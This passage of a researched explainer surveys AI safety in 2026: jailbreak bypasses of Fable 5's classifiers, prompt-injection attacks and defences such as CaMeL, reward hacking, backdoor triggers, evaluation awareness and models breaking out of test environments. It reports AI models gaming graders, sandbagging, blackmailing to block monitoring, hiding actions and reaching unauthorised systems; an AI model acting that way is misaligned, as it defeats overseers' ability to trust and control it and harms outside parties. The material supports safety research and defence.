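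When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, meaning attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic said at launch that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Switching to a weaker model is a clever compromise because a false alarm inconveniences an innocent user much less than a refusal would, so Anthropic can set the classifiers more strictly.

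Before the release, outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it wanted them to take enough time and resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

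The first complaints were that the safeguards were too strict. Fable's classifiers sent routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines to a weaker model, as Silicon Canals reported. Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, but dropped that policy within about a day after a backlash, according to Fortune (2026). When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general, public information, as SecurityWeek reported.

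Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

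Anthropic said the bypass exposed nothing unique to Fable, because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It said it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got only requests of this kind past them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but others can repeat the comparison with weaker models. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding.

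Part of the problem was that companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started drafting a scale with four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A universal jailbreak posted online could score high on all four.

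The release shows that a company can make a dangerous model available to almost everyone without first making misuse impossible. Anthropic did this about two months after deciding that a model of the same class was too risky for the public. But the public got only some of the model's capabilities. On its current support page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic still tells users to expect the system to fall back often to a weaker model, even for routine cybersecurity work. People in security or biology who need the full model have to apply for it, and Anthropic decides who gets access, sometimes in consultation with the US government.

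## Can a model be kept from obeying instructions hidden in what it reads?

No developer has yet trained a language model to ignore planted instructions reliably. However, developers can design the software around a model to limit the damage if it follows such instructions, and some of these limits hold however clever the attack is. These designs also reduce what the agent can do.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

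Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website makes a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into, say, a search box. If an attacker types SQL there, the database may run it, and the attacker may be able to read or change everything stored in the database.

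Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database uses the text only to fill the gap, even if the text looks like a command.

Nothing in a language model enforces a boundary between commands and data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, an applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to disregard instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to obey them but doesn't rule it out, because the label is just more text to the model. Blocking known phrases doesn't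 help much, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never get a fix like the one for SQL injection. The argument is about current language models, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates commands from data. In the meantime, the advice is to assume the model can be fooled and to restrict what it can do.

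OpenAI took a similar view of the agent in its Atlas web browser. According to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams that target people. The company trained a model to attack the agent and rewarded it for succeeding. In one resulting attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks it finds. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

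### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

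| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check that should reveal an attack | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
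| A secret check that should reveal an attack | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Attacks on MetaSecAlign, for example, succeeded 96% of the time here, compared with a previously reported 2% on a standard set of attacks. On a selection of defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers didn't limit their computing power much, and in the tests of detectors their software had access to the detector's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be for a criminal to break it. They still think detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

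A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the attackers knew about the defence and could change their approach after each failure. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence does not prove that it is secure.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan had succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts to make Claude Opus 5 obey instructions planted in coding tasks. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. In a later round of tests, published with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the old attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts and the new one in 90.93%. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it tested them on, an advantage real attackers rarely have, but the difference between the two rates in the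 later tests comes from the change of attacker.

### How often attacks on current agents succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

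The table below gives more recent results. The results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which include comparisons by Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which date from February 2026. "Screen control" means the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | After repeated attempts |
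|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks, earlier version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |
| Screen control | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Screen control | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios after 200 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
| The same, with extra safeguards | Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
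| Web browsing, with all safeguards | Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0 of 110 scenarios after 10 |

Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. In the test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20% of the time with 15. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 15 would succeed 38% of the time. As with other failures, some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

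The extra safeguards in the coding test were probes that check what the model has read for planted instructions. They cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes are therefore much more useful if the company notices the failed attempts and stops the attacker early.

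The web-browsing result seems to be the best evidence that the problem has been solved, but it doesn't rule out further failures. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.7% in similar ones. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. One of them did get through the full safeguards on Claude Fable 5. When Opus 5 got a similar result in July, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, The Decoder suggested that it "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers.

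Fable 5.1's poor coding result comes from a safeguard against misuse that switches suspected cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to fool. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks were on its responses, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifiers may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. But it shows that a safeguard against one kind of failure can make another more common.

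Even a 0.1% success rate is high for an attack that is easy to repeat. If a million email assistants each had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying a planted message, an attacker who sent one to each would hijack about 1,000 of them. In reality, assistants that run on the same model will tend to fail on the same messages, so one message might work on most of them and another on none. An attacker with an account can test messages on their own assistant to find one that works before sending it to anyone else.

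Developers still treated the problem as open in late 2026. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities. In November, the company Reflection announced in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it and other frontier developers were sponsoring a three-week public contest, with large prizes for prompt injections that work on agents in real products.

### An assistant that reads email and sends payments

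A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the harm that follows. Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to do this in 2025. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, had proposed an earlier version of the idea, in which one model plans and another reads. He explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

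Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the bill the plumber emailed me today." Unlike CaMeL, an ordinary agent reads the messages in the inbox before deciding what to do. If one of them contains an instruction to send £2,000 to a stranger, the agent, which also has access to the bank account, might obey.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

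```
email = find_email(sender="plumber", date="today")
bill = reading_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
3. A separate reading model extracts the amount and the account number. This model has no tools, so it can't send money even if the email fools it. The software marks both values as untrusted because they came from the email.
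4. Before it sends the payment, the software checks a policy. In this example, it may pay up to £200 to an account the user has already saved, but must ask the user about anything else.

An email that demands a second payment now has no effect, because the program contains only one payment and the planning model never sees the email. An email with a false account number may fool the reading model, but the software will ask the user before paying a stranger. If an email misstates a £180 bill as £200, the payment goes through and the plumber gets £20 too much, which benefits the attacker only if the attacker is the plumber.

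Unlike the twelve broken defences, the first of these protections doesn't depend on how a model responds to an attack. No wording can add a payment to a program that the planning model has already written. This meets the second standard of "solved", a proof under stated assumptions, but only for the choice of actions. The assumptions are that the software has no bugs and that the user's request contains no hidden instructions, which it may if the user pasted in text from a website.

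The protection against false account numbers is weaker, since it relies on sensible policies and an attentive user. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because people have to write and maintain the policies and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that an attacker can still manipulate what the user reads. If the user only wants a summary of an email, instructions hidden in the email can make the reading model write a false one without using any tools.

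### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is an elaborate version of the more general idea that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes this principle and describes six designs that follow it to different degrees. The table applies them to the payments assistant.

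| Design | How the assistant would work | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands, such as "pay my saved gas bill", and never sees the results | Nothing through the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of steps before it reads any email | Change the amount or recipient of a planned payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools checks each email and answers only whether it is a bill | Get itself counted as a bill |
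| Dual model | A planning model handles details from emails only through labels such as "account 1" | Change the details behind the labels |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change details, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Much the same as before, since this mainly protects against instructions pasted into the request |

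The action selector is the safest of these designs and the least useful. It can't pay the plumber, because the amount is in an email it isn't allowed to read. The others let information from emails affect the payment, so an attacker can affect it too.

Asking the user to approve every payment is simpler than any of these designs, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions in general. Confirmation works reasonably well with a careful user and a large screen, but it is much less reliable on a smartwatch or when an attacker has hidden private information in a reply that looks harmless.

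### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but it also stops agents from completing many ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that with CaMeL, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so stronger models may lose less under CaMeL's restrictions.

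Other tests found bigger drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In a harder test in *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks. An agent without a defence completed 35% of the tasks, and 51% of the attacks on it succeeded. *CapLite* (2026), which used small models, found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. All three papers present rival defences, so their researchers had little incentive to make CaMeL perform well.

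The design's drawbacks come largely from having to plan before reading anything. If the plumber's email says that the bill is on a website, a program written to find the bill in the email will fail, whereas an ordinary agent would open the website. The planning model can include a step for this, but it has to predict that the step may be needed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that control a screen, where a plan has to cover many things that might appear. The models generated about 35 times as many tokens as before.

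Adding more possibilities to the plan also gives an attacker more ways to influence what the assistant does. Suppose the program includes the rule "if the bill is overdue, add the late fee". An attacker can't use an email to add a new action, but can trigger this one by falsely claiming that the bill is overdue. With enough such rules, the assistant would be almost as flexible as an ordinary agent, and an attacker could steer it almost as freely. Some requests don't fit the design, such as "Do whatever my boss asks in today's email", which requires the agent to take instructions from an email. CaMeL prevents this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, identifies the same limitation in designs that keep outside text away from the planner.

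The protection can also disappear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched information about job applicants from a database, a second summarised it, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the third agent received the summary as part of its instructions. A command planted in the database therefore reached that agent's planning model, and the agent sent the applicants' data to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

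They fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data to each other separately, as in a parameterised query. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix, which reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points. The attacks were not very strong, since none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection. The better reason to trust the fix is that the software blocks outside data from entering another agent's instructions.

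David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the user has no right to move the user's money, so under this rule an assistant that has read the email shouldn't be able to either. An assistant meant to pay emailed bills has to break the rule, and the list of saved accounts and the £200 limit determine how much an attacker can gain from that.

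## Can training remove deception and unauthorised actions?

Training can make particular kinds of deception and unauthorised action much rarer, but nobody has shown that it removes them. These failures can happen without an attacker, and training itself can cause them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that passes a test would behave as well in a situation its developer did not think to test.

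### How rewards teach a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores a model's attempts at a task. It can reward only what it can check. If it checks code with ten tests, a program that solves the problem gets the same reward as one that just contains the ten expected answers. Researchers call exploiting such loopholes reward hacking.

As an invented example, suppose that honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time and that cheating attempts would pass 90% of the time. The developer's checks catch a share $c$ of the cheats and give them no reward. Cheating still earns more on average if

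$$0.9\,(1-c) > 0.3,$$

so the checks have to catch more than two-thirds of the cheats before honesty pays. If the task is impossible, an honest attempt earns nothing, and cheating pays unless the checks catch every cheat or deduct points for it.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), training tasks that a model can cheat at, or can't complete without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026, the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, kept addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

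By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions. Some faulty tasks still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat at programming may start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. MacDiarmid and colleagues demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by training models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes, then testing them in other settings. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

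The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't learn other kinds of misconduct as a result. A plausible explanation is that the model's training text links cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens that behaviour too, while permitted cheating doesn't have the same associations.

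Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Once the model had learned to cheat almost every time, they put it in simulated scenarios where it could, for example, frame a colleague or use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Five training runs ended with combined scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. With inoculation prompting, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

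They also tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of all four runs outscoring the other five would be 1 in 126. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

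Other replications have been less clear. Jose and Stastny mention one by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that some of the original study's tests found no misbehaviour in a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training. Successful reward hacking had stayed very rare in that part of o3's training, so there may have been little of it to generalise into other misbehaviour.

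In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own faulty training tasks, then tested it in simulations based partly on that summer's real break-ins. The model escaped from its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to other companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went as far. Anthropic had picked these tasks for their faults, whereas only a minority of tasks in ordinary training are faulty. The experiment shows that reward hacking can cause dangerous behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

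### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Training a model on good examples, the obvious way to correct bad behaviour, may not remove it. Early evidence came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The bad behaviour survived standard safety training, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Training on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

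Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that triggers can arise by accident when a developer mixes bad training data with good. This weakens the objection that the earlier experiment was artificial because developers don't normally plant triggers in their own models. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the misaligned answers. In half of the tests, they also told the model to format its answer as a piece of code.

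| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers in code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples passed the standard test but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code. A developer who asked only the test's plain questions would wrongly conclude that the good data had solved the problem. Inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence permitting the bad behaviour during training, had a similar flaw. That sentence could later trigger the behaviour, and so could harmless sentences of the same form, even ones with the opposite meaning.

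These were small experiments on older models. The effect was also weaker when the researchers trained a model on its own outputs or included written reasoning, which is closer to how frontier developers work. The remedies still reduced misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. But a developer can't safely infer from a clean result on a standard test that the misbehaviour has gone.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

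A model whose goal is to help its user and one whose goal is to score highly will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, researchers have to test cases where the grader rewards something other than what people want. In one test, a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

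Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, turned this idea into a systematic measurement. They used versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They fine-tuned each model on invented memos, articles and guides, because describing a grader's preferences in the prompt might look like a trap. One copy got documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described leadership's preferences as well because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everybody else wanted the same thing.

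Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues counted how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly rewarded, and a second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% is not mainly the effect of documents that encouraged lying. The larger change came from the documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing. This is reassuring only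 for situations in which the model expects a grader.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. In these tests, the models made a harmless choice between two coding styles. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat increased its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

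The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 tested also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. The result is therefore a reason to worry about what that later training has to undo, but it doesn't measure how often the released o3 breaks promises.

### Training against covert actions

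In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment on reducing covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models, including o3, to follow written principles against such actions. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. The released o3 occasionally wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the rate of covert actions changed when Schoen and colleagues added or removed such reasoning. Recognising a test was therefore one reason the models behaved better. Højmark and colleagues report that the training also carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

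An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it doesn't recognise a test and in 0.1% of those where it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, it will misbehave in

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 0.1\% \approx 8\%$$

of them. If further training teaches it to recognise 99% of the tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%. That looks like a fortyfold improvement, but real users, who aren't running tests, would still see misbehaviour 10% of the time if the model took their requests for the real thing.

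A model's awareness of tests can grow even when nobody trains for it. OpenAI found that o3's stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses on those tests during a stage of training that included no alignment tasks. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of that stage to 0.7% in the o3 released after further training. The share of responses that included reasoning about oversight or grading also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave reasoning about oversight and grading out of its written thoughts.

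The later training didn't reduce misbehaviour in every test. In one where a high score would stop the model's release, misbehaviour such as deliberately doing badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of responses.

Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own tests. It chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including attempted murder, because the model often said it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done much the same, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes. The near-zero rate Leike reports for blackmail and similar behaviour starts with Sonnet 4.5, so part of the drop may come from models recognising the scenarios.

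### Known tests and new situations

A lower failure rate on a known test is weaker evidence than a lower failure rate in new situations, even if the model never suspects it is being tested. Once developers know about a failure, they can add training tasks that resemble it, and the test then partly measures how well the model learned those tasks. A test suite may also cover few situations. The suite that Anthropic declined to report for Haiku 4.5 consisted of many variants of three scenarios.

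Events in 2026 showed how much a suite can miss. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The model kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

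Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release checks of misbehaviour this severe. None of those checks had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the exercise was real. The company has since built tests that combine the two. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one. Low scores on these tests will also gradually become less informative now that Anthropic uses them before each release.

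Better evidence comes from tests that developers keep separate from training. On a new test of biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing), Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of the Claude models Anthropic compared. Adding more alignment tasks to training reduced biased reasoning on this test, although Anthropic had not built those tasks around the test. This suggests the training had an effect beyond its own examples, at least for one kind of failure.

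The most relevant evidence comes from actual use, where failures persist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting round access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on real websites, with minimal harm.

### What a model's internal states can reveal

Asking a model what it did, or reading its written reasoning, often isn't enough to tell whether it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, and their reasoning often hadn't mentioned it.

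Interpretability research tries to get round this by examining the numbers inside a network as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used it to look for unstated awareness of tests in six open-weight models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other, then averaged the differences to get a direction $v$. The score for any new prompt with internal numbers $a$ is

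$$s = a \cdot v,$$

which is high if the prompt looks like real use to the model and low if it looks like a test.

This score correctly orders a randomly chosen pair of one real conversation and one test question more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness that it was a test. A model may therefore have detected a test even if it doesn't mention it. The measurement is crude, however, because test questions differ from real conversations in style as well as purpose, and the score did not help predict which responses would mention the test.

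Evidence from inside a model is most useful when the model's behaviour shows no problem. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model. Højmark and colleagues report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

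These methods can raise suspicion more easily than they can confirm or dismiss it. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its analysis of Mythos 5's internal states gave weak evidence that the model's statements might not match them. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), earlier comparisons between probes of internal states and monitors that read only text gave mixed results. The paper's own probes, trained on a wider range of falsehoods, detected models lying about a hidden goal, which earlier probes had failed to do.

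OpenAI warns that training a model until the probes stop raising alarms may teach it to avoid detection. Such training would also make the probes another known test instead of an independent source of evidence.

### Have developers fixed the failures that matter?

Optimists can point out that the failures developers have measured and worked on have mostly become rarer. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, and the newer Claude models did better on the simulated break-in and the separate test of biased reasoning. Engineers can also find and repair faulty training tasks, which are one important cause of these failures. If each newly discovered failure leads to better tasks and tests, models could become reliable without anyone proving that they are.

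Pessimists can reply that this record consists mainly of failures that somebody already knew to look for. The Anthropic post that mentions progress on blackmail also describes new cases, in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. In April 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals of its own, but noted that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The more powerful Mythos 5 then showed a severe form of this tendency in circumstances that no test had covered.

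The pessimists have the stronger argument about what a developer can know before release. If models fail a fixed set of tests less often, the developer can be more confident about the failures those tests cover. To be confident about other failures, it would need to see serious surprises become rarer from one model to the next, even as people look harder for them. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no other case as severe. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, but Anthropic was searching for a kind of failure it already knew about.

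## Do larger and more capable models become easier or harder to make safe?

More capable models make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they are not reliably better at resisting attackers, and each failure can do more damage. The total harm a model does can therefore rise even as its failure rate falls.

Suppose a company gives an agent a million tasks. The old model fails once in 10,000 tasks, and each failure costs £100 to put right. The new model fails a tenth as often, but the company trusts it with bigger jobs, so each failure costs £10,000. The expected harm, which is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the cost per failure, rises from £10,000 to £100,000.

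| Model | Failure rate | Failures | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | £100 | £10,000 |
| New, with bigger jobs | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| New, with losses capped at £200 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | £200 | £2,000 |

The new model looks safer in both cases if you count only incidents. But with the bigger jobs, it would have to fail no more than once in a million tasks to match the old model's total.

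The last row shows that the company partly controls how much damage a failure can do. A spending limit like the one on the payments assistant can make the better model safer overall. But a spending limit doesn't help if a model explains to someone how to make a weapon, and the damage that could result grows with what the model knows.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether more capable models also do better on safety tests. It combined 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and general knowledge into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable of two models always gets the better safety score, and −100% means it always gets the worse one.

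| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
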